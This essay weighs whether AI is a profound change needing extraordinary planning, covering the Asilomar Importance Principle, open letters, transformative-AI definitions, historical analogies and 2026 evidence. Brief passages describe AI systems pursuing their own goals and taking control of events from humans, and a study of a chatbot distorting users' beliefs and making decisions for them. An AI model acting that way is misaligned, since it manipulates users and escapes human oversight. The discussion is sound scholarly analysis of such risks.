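# Is AI a Profound Change That Calls for Extraordinary Planning?

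## The claim and its parts

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short guidelines for the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, company executives, economists and philosophers agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, hosted the conference. Five of the principles concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and the last five appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

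Number 20, in that last group, is labeled "Importance". The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) states there that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and that people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources". The Importance Principle thus joins a forecast, hedged with "could" and given no date, to a recommendation. "Commensurate" means that a larger change warrants more preparation.

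The principle does not define "advanced". Many readers take it to mean something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. But Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes AGI as AI that can surpass human cognitive abilities across all tasks. A system that beat people at nine tasks in ten would meet the first definition but not the second, so two people can disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they agree about what every existing machine can do.

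### Drafting and approval

Before the Asilomar conference, staff at the Future of Life Institute read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps that they could turn into principles. They surveyed the participants and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups went through the draft, added several principles and in some cases wrote rival versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90 percent supported, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

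The programme in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists prominent guests, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (both then at OpenAI), Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But the institute chose the guests, so the vote measured agreement only among them, not across the field. Requiring 90 percent agreement also favours statements that people with very different forecasts can accept. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described a major change coming "over unknown timescales".

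More people signed the principles afterwards. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (State of California, 2023), a resolution proposed in the state legislature in June 2023, reproduced all 23 principles, expressed support for them as guiding values, and listed the signatories as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

### What "commensurate" might mean

Principle 21, on risks, overlaps with the Importance Principle but sets a different rule. It applies to harms from any AI system, advanced or not, and requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A one percent chance of an accident that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, the same as an accident certain to kill 10,000. The Importance Principle instead ties effort to the size of the change, good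 or bad, and refers to probability only through the word "could".

Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University found even the rule on risks ambiguous. In an interview for Conn (2017), *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, he pointed out that "commensurate" might refer to the probability of a harm, the level of damage or expected utility, and that these can lead to different conclusions. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a 0.000001 percent chance of happening, and he feared that the size of the stakes would outweigh the low probability. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 deaths, so the worry is weaker than it sounds. The expected toll becomes unmanageably large only if one also counts the people who would never be born, because their number has no obvious limit.

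Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very capable AI, had a more basic complaint. He told Conn that attention should be proportional to how useful it is expected to be, not to the expected impact of the risk. A large risk that nobody can reduce deserves less effort than a smaller one that people can do something about. Both principles leave out this consideration, usually called tractability, which is how much an additional unit of effort or money improves the outcome.

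### Change before AI is advanced

The institute also published Conn (2017), *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, a discussion of the Importance Principle. Two interviewees thought the word "advanced" placed the change too late. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who taught law at the University of Texas at Austin and ran AI-Austin.org, expected AI to bring profound change before anyone would call it advanced. She concluded that planning had to cover the technology's growth, not just its end point, though she thought civic institutions do little to encourage long-term planning.

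Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that ordinary computers had already revolutionised the economy and daily life. He guessed that AI would have a greater effect, "well before" anyone built what he called strong AI. He added that it would be hard to plan for.

Others in the discussion came at the point from different sides. Guruduth Banavar of IBM Research considered autonomous AI too far off to plan around, and still expected people working together with AI to transform life on the planet. Bart Selman of Cornell worried about weak systems that people mistake for clever ones, such as a self-driving car with no idea that it is driving. (Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, objected that the principle would fit almost any society-changing technology.)

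Dan Weld of the University of Washington gave Conn the most concrete example when discussing principle 21. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes through an automated system far less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had harmed nobody. Weld said the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and its power to act. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to wait for AGI before taking precautions. The example is much weaker as evidence of profound change, because it was one firm's loss on one morning. Neither Firth-Butterfield nor Ermon gave a date or a measure for checking the prediction later.

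### The claim in 2023 and 2026

The institute returned to the Importance Principle in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter quoted the principle in full, complained that such planning "is not happening", and specified some of what "commensurate" would require. It called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic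 and political disruption.

The letter asked for less than is commonly believed. The Future of Life Institute explained in its FAQ that the letter did not imply a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. No pause followed, and current models are far more powerful than GPT-4, as Karpf observes in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*.

On July 13, 2026, a group of economists made a related claim in three points. "We Must Act Now" begins with the possibility that AI becomes "radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build the "incentives, guardrails,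 and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (on leave at the AI company Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of the research organisation METR. Brynjolfsson had sat on the organising committee at Asilomar. More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and the total was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories included Paul Krugman, on the political left, and Niall Ferguson, on the right. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* also lists OpenAI's finance chief and Google DeepMind's chief scientist.

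The statement proposes no policy, pause or budget. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* notes the lack of any specific request and reports that better data is one of Brynjolfsson's highest priorities. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but told Guggenheim that it was too weak because it set no principle for government to pursue.

Signing also did not require a forecast of fast economic growth. Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of a transformation on this scale can endorse a sentence built on "may" and "could". Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a long-standing sceptic of large productivity forecasts, signed, but told Guggenheim that AI could do about 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years. He thought that would be hugely disruptive, but he called much larger near-term predictions for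 entry-level work unrealistic. Two days after the release, he and another signatory, Tyler Cowen, disagreed about automation on Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Cowen credited automation with linking mass production to shared prosperity. Acemoglu argued that automation reduces workers' share of income unless other innovations create new tasks for them. The signatures are decent evidence that many economists now take a large and fast change seriously, but not of how many expect one.

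The people who refused to sign are in some ways more informative, because several accepted the forecast but rejected the recommendation. The economist David Henderson agreed with the first two points, but in *This Is Something* he objected to the word "steer", which sounded to him like government control. The economics writer Noah Smith doubted that steering is possible at all. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), he wrote that in 1765 James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, let alone whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

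Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author and another Asilomar participant, thought "may" was too weak a verb for AI's growing power, though he doubted that an unprecedented transformation would come by 2030. He objected to building guardrails before anyone knows what the effects are. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he rewrote the letter's ending as a call for the capability to respond quickly. Korinek answered in the organisers' release that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

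### Five premises

Henderson, Smith and McAfee could each accept a large change and still decline to sign because the argument has several parts that can fail separately. To get from the Importance Principle to extraordinary planning, meaning preparation that goes beyond ordinary policy in its scale, its powers or how early it starts, one needs all of the following:

1. The change would be very large.
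2. It is near, or has begun.
3. Choices that people make now affect how it goes.
4. Preparation must come before the change.
5. Preparing does more good than the same resources would do elsewhere.

Economists usually measure an economy's size by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is GDP divided by hours worked. If hours worked grow by 0.5 percent in a year and labour productivity by 1.5 percent, GDP grows by about 2 percent. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing at 20 percent would double in less than four.

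Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more machines, so economists also calculate total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − a × growth in capital − (1 − a) × growth in labour

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1.5 percent. Capital and labour each account for one percentage point of the growth in output, and the remaining point is total factor productivity, a common but rough measure of technological progress. These figures don't measure political power or the risk of extinction, so a change in the history of life could be under way without appearing in them.

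The premises on size and nearness have to be true of the same change, so an advocate cannot use AGI to show that the change is large and today's software to show that it is near. Firth-Butterfield and Ermon make nearness easier to defend, because their account does not require anyone to show that AGI is close, but the nearer change may also be smaller.

Smith objects to the premise about choices, and McAfee objects mainly to the one about preparing in advance. These objections are different because a government might be able to influence how AI affects workers and still do better by waiting until it can see the effects, provided it can then move fast enough.

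Soares found the last premise missing in 2017. It does not require certainty about the other four. Someone who gives each of them an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent (though they are not quite), should put the chance that all four hold at about 41 percent. Preparation could be worthwhile at 41 percent, or even 4 percent, if it is cheap and makes a real difference to the outcome, but it could be a waste at 90 percent if nobody knows what to do with the money.

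## What would count as a profound change

The claim that AI will bring a profound change can mean at least four things. AI might be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. It might bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, after which economies grew faster and people lived much longer. People might stop being the main force behind historical events. Or AI might be a change in the history of life, comparable to the appearance of complex animals. Taken literally, the Importance Principle is about the history of life, but most of the evidence concerns general-purpose technologies.

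### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions raise productivity growth only temporarily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were buying their first bulbs, and then the effect faded. The dynamo's effect lasted because it kept leading to new inventions.

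A general-purpose technology spreads widely, prompts related inventions and keeps improving at its core. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, apply these three tests to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They find that adoption is wide, though many people use it only occasionally. Related inventions include software agents that handle medical paperwork or edit and test computer code. The core improvement is the easiest to measure. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of almost 60. The economists call the evidence "suggestive" in one paper and "clear" in another, and they expect the gains to take a long time.

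Few technologies pass these tests, but the tests still set a low bar for a profound change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists eight general-purpose technologies since 1770, including factories, railways and mass production, or about one per generation. Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, doubts that AI even begins a new one. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she treats it as a development within the computing revolution that started with the microprocessor in the 1970s.

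AI could be a bigger change than electricity if it makes research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues also think generative AI does this, and call it an "invention in the method of invention". Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that a new method of invention was the essence of the industrial revolution, which produced little rapid productivity growth at first but raised technological progress in the long run. AI's effects could therefore resemble electricity's for decades before they proved larger.

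### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted a term for AI with effects on that larger scale. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least "comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version that any of the following would satisfy:

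- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

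Karnofsky acknowledged that neither version strictly implies the other. The short one depends on what happens to the world, while much of the detailed one depends on what machines could do. A system might be able to do most jobs years before employers, regulators and customers let it. Supporters of the normal technology view, who expect AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, emphasize that delay.

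His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later found that most people who read the short definition thought it meant something milder. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he suspects that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" is partly to blame. The phrase sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change, because its numbering counts electricity as the second industrial revolution and computing as the third. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world war, or the supposed second and third revolutions.

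Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the definitions were too vague or too broad. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying how radical. Another covered any AI that can do more than a narrow task, such as playing a video game, but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very wide range. They also found the comparison with the industrial revolution unclear, because nobody had said which effects had to be comparable.

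They proposed that a transformative change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Such changes then differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and in extremity (how far they go). This gives three levels:

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
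| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same, with radical shifts in measures of progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* uses "radically transformative AI" for what Karnofsky calls "transformative AI". Two people can therefore both forecast transformative AI while one expects a change on the scale of electricity and the other expects one on the scale of the industrial revolution.

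The levels are an improvement, but irreversibility excludes less than it seems to, since even a keyboard layout can be irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as an example of a technology that nobody can dislodge. The most extreme level still relies on a comparison with the industrial revolution, so it is only as precise as the historical record.

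### What the industrial revolution changed

Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution to about 1760–1830. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* collects estimates for the world from 1000 BCE onwards. GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars (a unit that adjusts for differences in prices), stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Growth averaged about 0.8 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6 percent in the second half and 2.3 percent in the twentieth century.

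Average life expectancy probably fluctuated between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* gives a world average of 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, so nearly all of the worldwide gain came at least seventy years after Britain's Industrial Revolution ended. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that industrialisation caused these improvements, though he thinks the assumption is quite plausibly wrong.

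In England itself the change was slow. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that productivity grew by 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. Even the later rate is only about half a percent a year, which would be disappointing today.

Wages took even longer to rise. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recounts the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Handloom weavers fared worst. Their pay collapsed and they worked 18-hour days after power looms took over their trade. One explanation for the lag is that machines displaced workers faster than new kinds of work appeared. Bouscasse and colleagues instead blame rapid population growth, and Crafts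 denies that the episode is a template for a technology doing serious harm to workers' living standards. If population growth was the cause, the stagnation is a poor guide to how AI will affect wages.

Average living standards seem to have improved more than wages. The American think tank AIER reports that GDP per person rose by 32 percent between 1800 and 1850, while a broader measure of welfare, devised by Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong, rose by 39 percent. But Gallardo-Albarrán, writing for LSE in 2022, warned that higher material standards did not always bring better health or shorter working hours.

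The largest change in recorded history could thus look ordinary for decades to the people living through it. That helps those who expect transformative AI, because modest productivity figures today do not rule it out. But it also makes their forecast hard to refute, since they could still compare AI to the industrial revolution after fifty years of unremarkable statistics.

### Who directs history, and the history of life

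On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky later described a change that, unlike the industrial revolution, might not leave people in charge of events. He imagines AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which he calls a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. The faster research could soon produce "digital people" (conscious minds that run as software and can be copied) or AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Humans as they are now might then be a small minority, irrelevant to most of what happens, or extinct.

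A change in who directs history could happen in a less exotic way. If AI systems made most of the important decisions in companies, armies and governments, people could live in comfort and still have lost control of events. GDP would not measure that loss and might rise.

Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* illustrates a change in the history of life with the evolution of bacteria into complex animals. Karnofsky thinks that whatever ends up in control of events might build very stable civilisations, with fixed values, that populate the galaxy for billions of years. Conn described a change of nearly this scale in the Future of Life Institute's discussion of the Importance Principle, writing that many expect advanced AI to be a far bigger change than fire, agriculture and the industrial revolution. She quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy,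 who called over-preparation impossible. That conclusion does not follow from the size of the change, because resources spent on preparation always have other uses.

Economists can use prices and surveys to test whether AI is a general-purpose technology, and they can compare growth rates with those of the nineteenth century. But nothing has taken control of events from humans before, so the case for a change that large depends on reasoning about what future systems could and would do.

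### Five earlier technologies

Kishtainy cites Crafts's finding that steam power brought gains only after 1830, more than sixty years after James Watt improved the engine, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. It is also unclear whether steam's effect was large enough to count as an industrial revolution on its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreement that any single technology has caused a change of that size, and they attribute such changes to clusters of technologies acting together with social conditions. Engineers eventually replaced most steam engines in factories and on railways, but the growth that began with them continued.

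Electricity also took effect slowly, because factories had to rebuild their production lines to benefit from it. It is now close to irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that trying to eliminate it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Yet they conclude that electricity alone did not change civilisation as deeply as farming or industrialisation did.

Nuclear weapons are hard to classify. They arrived quickly, less than seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938, and nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. They have few economic uses, so they fail the tests for a general-purpose technology and barely affect GDP. But they permanently changed how great powers fight and bargain, and a large enough nuclear war could do more harm than the industrial revolution did good. A technology can therefore threaten the course of history without being as widely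 useful as electricity, and economic statistics are a poor way to detect that kind of danger.

The internet spread quickly, and Kishtainy notes that the productivity gains from information technology were faster and larger than the early gains from steam. But computing has not produced an upturn in income and life expectancy comparable to the one that followed industrialisation. Many businesses could no longer function without the internet. Social media spread even faster, but it has had the smallest economic effect of the five and is the easiest to reverse, because a government could close a platform without endangering the food supply.

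In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews a similar list of shifts, from writing and the printing press to nuclear weapons and the internet. He argues that none was a true singularity, a break so sharp that existing laws and institutions stop working, because societies eventually absorbed each one. This is weaker evidence than it seems. His list includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which the Aztec and Inca states did not survive. Historians also come only from civilisations that lasted, so the surviving record favours cases where societies adapted. Makrehchi makes an exception for the technology's worst-case risks, which he thinks could be singular even if AI's typical effects are governable.

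### Does the principle fit any important technology?

A common objection is that the Importance Principle fits almost any technology that changes society. Toby Walsh raised it in an interview for Conn (2017), *Toby Walsh Interview*, saying that the principle would be true of the steam engine and, in some sense, of social media, and could be true of the internet and fire. He added that people had failed to plan well for the last three. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Dan Weld said that many of the Asilomar principles would hold equally for biotechnology or pesticides. He thought that naming AI implied a much bigger concern about it than about other technologies, and he considered this wrong for many of the principles.

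Walsh signed the principles and said that whatever should apply to a groundbreaking technology should apply to AI, so he was not arguing against preparation. His objection still allows for "commensurate" care but gives AI no special status, so if AI is comparable to electricity, it deserves the same care that electricity did.

The usual reply is that AI is faster, broader or harder to reverse. Walsh largely agreed about speed. He reckoned that the industrial revolution took about 50 years to have a real impact because people had to pay for large machines, whereas software scales quickly. On breadth, *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) points out that farming and manufacturing began in particular sectors and regions, while AI is entering virtually all industries and countries at once.

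However, a technology can spread quickly and still take a long time to have large effects. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics gradually and unevenly. Forecasts that overlook this delay can predict change too early. In January 2017, Walsh warned taxi and truck drivers that their jobs would be at severe risk in less than a decade, but almost ten years later people still do most of that driving.

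Breadth and irreversibility do not distinguish AI either, since electricity has both. Makrehchi does identify one relevant difference from nuclear weapons: they require rare materials and complex infrastructure, while anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, instead relies on a combination of features: AI automates cognitive tasks, scales globally, has general uses and matters for national security. Each feature has some precedent, but no earlier technology had all of them to the same degree.

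The best answer to Walsh is that AI might replace people in most kinds of work, including research and decision-making. Steam engines and computers took over some tasks but created others that only people could do, and neither chose what to do next. Garfinkel thinks AI is already emerging as a general-purpose technology, but he would compare it with the Neolithic and industrial revolutions only if it eventually replaces human labour in most domains. Walsh is therefore right about AI as a general-purpose technology, and the case for treating it as exceptional depends on a forecast that it will become more than that.

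### "Transformative" and "most important"

Karnofsky makes a stronger claim in *The "most important century" blog post series* on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, because AI that automates research could bring a radically unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine, and because people alive now could shape it. In one version of the claim, this is the most important century for humans, since it is their best chance to influence a future in which they are no longer the main force. In the other, it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because enough of the long-run future becomes fixed.

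Karnofsky estimates that if something like PASTA arrives this century, the human version has at least a 50 percent chance and the galactic version at least 25 percent. Someone who put the chance of PASTA this century at 60 percent would then give the two versions overall chances of at least 30 percent and 15 percent. Karnofsky offers his figures as rough indications.

Transformative AI could come this century without making it the most important one. AI might remake work and double life expectancy by 2090 while people stay in control and nothing becomes permanent. People in a later century would then settle the larger questions. The industrial revolution was transformative, but that doesn't mean the hundred years after 1760 mattered more than every other century. This century could also be decisive for humans without transformative AI, for example if a nuclear war ended civilisation in 2070.

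Karnofsky also argues that the present is extraordinary on any view. Even if expansion into the galaxy began 100,000 years from now, people alive today would be among the first of a vast number. This is a good argument that we live in an unusual era, but that era would contain a thousand centuries, and the argument gives no reason to single out this one. Any given century is unlikely to be the most important, which raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. One objection is that earlier centuries mattered more because they set the course for this one. Karnofsky replies that the effects of actions that long ago were too chaotic for anyone to steer.

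He concedes that he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call, and that his general idea could be right even if this century turned out not to be the most important. Most decisions about preparation require only that the change would be large and that people could improve how it goes. Whether this century ranks first matters mainly to someone deciding whether to spend resources now or save them for a later century, when they might do more good.

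## Whether change must wait for advanced AI

Kay Firth-Butterfield and Stefano Ermon both said in 2017 that profound change did not have to wait for AGI or any other level of capability that people expect to mark the start of AI's largest effects. Neither explained why, but the argument has three steps. First, a system that does only some things well can still be useful enough for millions of people to adopt, especially since software costs little to copy. Second, small effects add up across those users. Third, people reorganise their work around the system, stop teaching the older way of doing things, and find it hard to go back.

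*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how that last step might go in companies. AI systems start with emails and paperwork, then take on complex projects, and eventually run departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. Managers who refuse to rely on AI lose to competitors who accept it. Each stage can look reasonable to the manager who approves it. But only the early stages involve limited AI. A system that could run a whole supply chain without human help would count as AGI on some definitions, so the later stages may depend on AI crossing a threshold.

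People can also depend on a system without losing control to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. A hospital may be unable to operate for a day without its scheduling software and still be free to replace it next year.

Wide use, serious harm and profound change are different. Wide use means that many people use a system regularly. Serious harm means deaths, injuries or large losses, and a system with very few users can cause it, as Knight Capital's trading program did. Profound change means at least an irreversible change in one domain, the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels. Firth-Butterfield and Ermon predicted profound change, so evidence of wide use or serious harm only partly supports their prediction.

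### No threshold, but no hurry either

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the normal technology view. In spring 2025, a new OpenAI model, o3, revived the question of whether AGI had arrived, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought it had. That May, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, that no capability threshold would bring sudden effects. They wrote that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

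They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and it affected war and diplomacy immediately. Nobody could recognise AGI so easily. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That depends on how companies and governments use AI, so no laboratory can test for it. It is also hard to test whether a machine truly understands, as some other definitions require. Definitions based on exam scores are easy to test, but a system can meet them without being much use.

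Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability (how well it solves the tasks people give it) from its power (how much it can change in the world). A very capable AI could not do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to keep people overseeing AI no matter how capable it becomes.

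They agree with Firth-Butterfield and Ermon that large effects will probably come long before AI resembles a person in every respect. But they expect those effects to take decades, because companies have to build products, train staff and change how they work. The two positions are compatible because the effects can begin early and still develop slowly.

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about AI improving itself, which might cause some sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. They also leave out military AI. In September 2025 they added, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that they hoped to detect when AI agents pass capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They called such thresholds necessary but not always sufficient. This is consistent with rejecting a single threshold for all fields, but it means that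 change in one field may still have to wait until AI is capable enough, and can then follow. Their view has otherwise held steady. A list of their essays includes one from June 2026 on why AI has not replaced software engineers and, they think, won't.

Their point about recognising AGI is convincing, but it does not settle whether the effects will be gradual. A trend can steepen sharply even if people don't agree on when that began.

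### Why the largest effects might still need a threshold

The opposing view is that AI's largest effects will begin only when it can replace researchers or whole jobs. AI that could do all the work of AI research might build a better successor, which would build the next one faster. Karnofsky's argument about PASTA relies on near-total automation because, if people still have to do one necessary step, their speed limits the whole process.

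Workers' influence follows a similar pattern. An accountant who hands nine tasks out of ten to AI still notices when something looks wrong, still draws a salary and can still threaten to resign, although the firm may need fewer accountants. Once AI does the tenth task as well, the firm needs none. Accountants could therefore keep much of their bargaining power until AI does all of their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will move to tasks that AI has not yet taken over, and that a lack of new findings is not what holds science back. But the two sides are partly discussing different changes. Those who believe in a threshold are mostly thinking of economic growth and control over events, while Firth-Butterfield was thinking of civic life, so both could be right.

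Schools, friendships, computer security and war are good places to look for change below the threshold. The test is imperfect because the models of 2026 are far better than anything available in 2017, and some people already call them AGI. But these models have not replaced researchers or most workers outright, so on the stricter view all the change so far has happened below the threshold.

### Schools and companions

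In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for every student, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). The bans are good evidence that students were already using AI widely, because districts rarely forbid things that students aren't doing.

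They are poor evidence of harm to learning, which researchers have hardly measured. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52, about 3 percent, that could test cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Education Week covered the review that November in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

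The bans also show that schools can resist AI. A district can impose a ban in one month and lift it in another, which does not suggest an irreversible change, although a ban does little about homework done on a laptop at home. The lasting effect might be on what students can do unaided by the time they leave school, and nobody will have good data on that for years.

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that they took most observers by surprise. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, was once worth more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and on October 12, 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot reported in November that 42 state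 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction, about 3 percent of its earlier value. The company announced that the service would keep running and that the buyer would get users' data, except that of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval.

A lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot caused a death, but if even some of the claims are right, systems that could not have done a researcher's job did very serious harm. Bart Selman told Conn that the risk of people overestimating machines would fade as the machines became smarter. The opposite seems likely with companion chatbots, because a more fluent one is easier to mistake for a friend.

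The best measurements of AI's everyday influence come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments for the user, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.

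On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 100,000 cases a day. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, because the words were not really theirs. Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. Users also rated these cases more highly than the average conversation, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

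The ratings mostly concern what a conversation might do to someone, because the researchers could rarely see what happened afterward. Sharma and colleagues also don't count every lost skill as a loss of control. For example, someone who relies on satellite navigation and never learned to steer by the stars lacks a skill but still chooses where to go.

### Software security and war

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had fixed in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

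Recording a flaw can be good news, because most of these mistakes were already in the software and have to be found before anyone can repair them. VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. But with more flaws recorded, the same share means attackers are exploiting about twice as many, roughly 1,400 of 100,000 compared with fewer than 700 the previous year.

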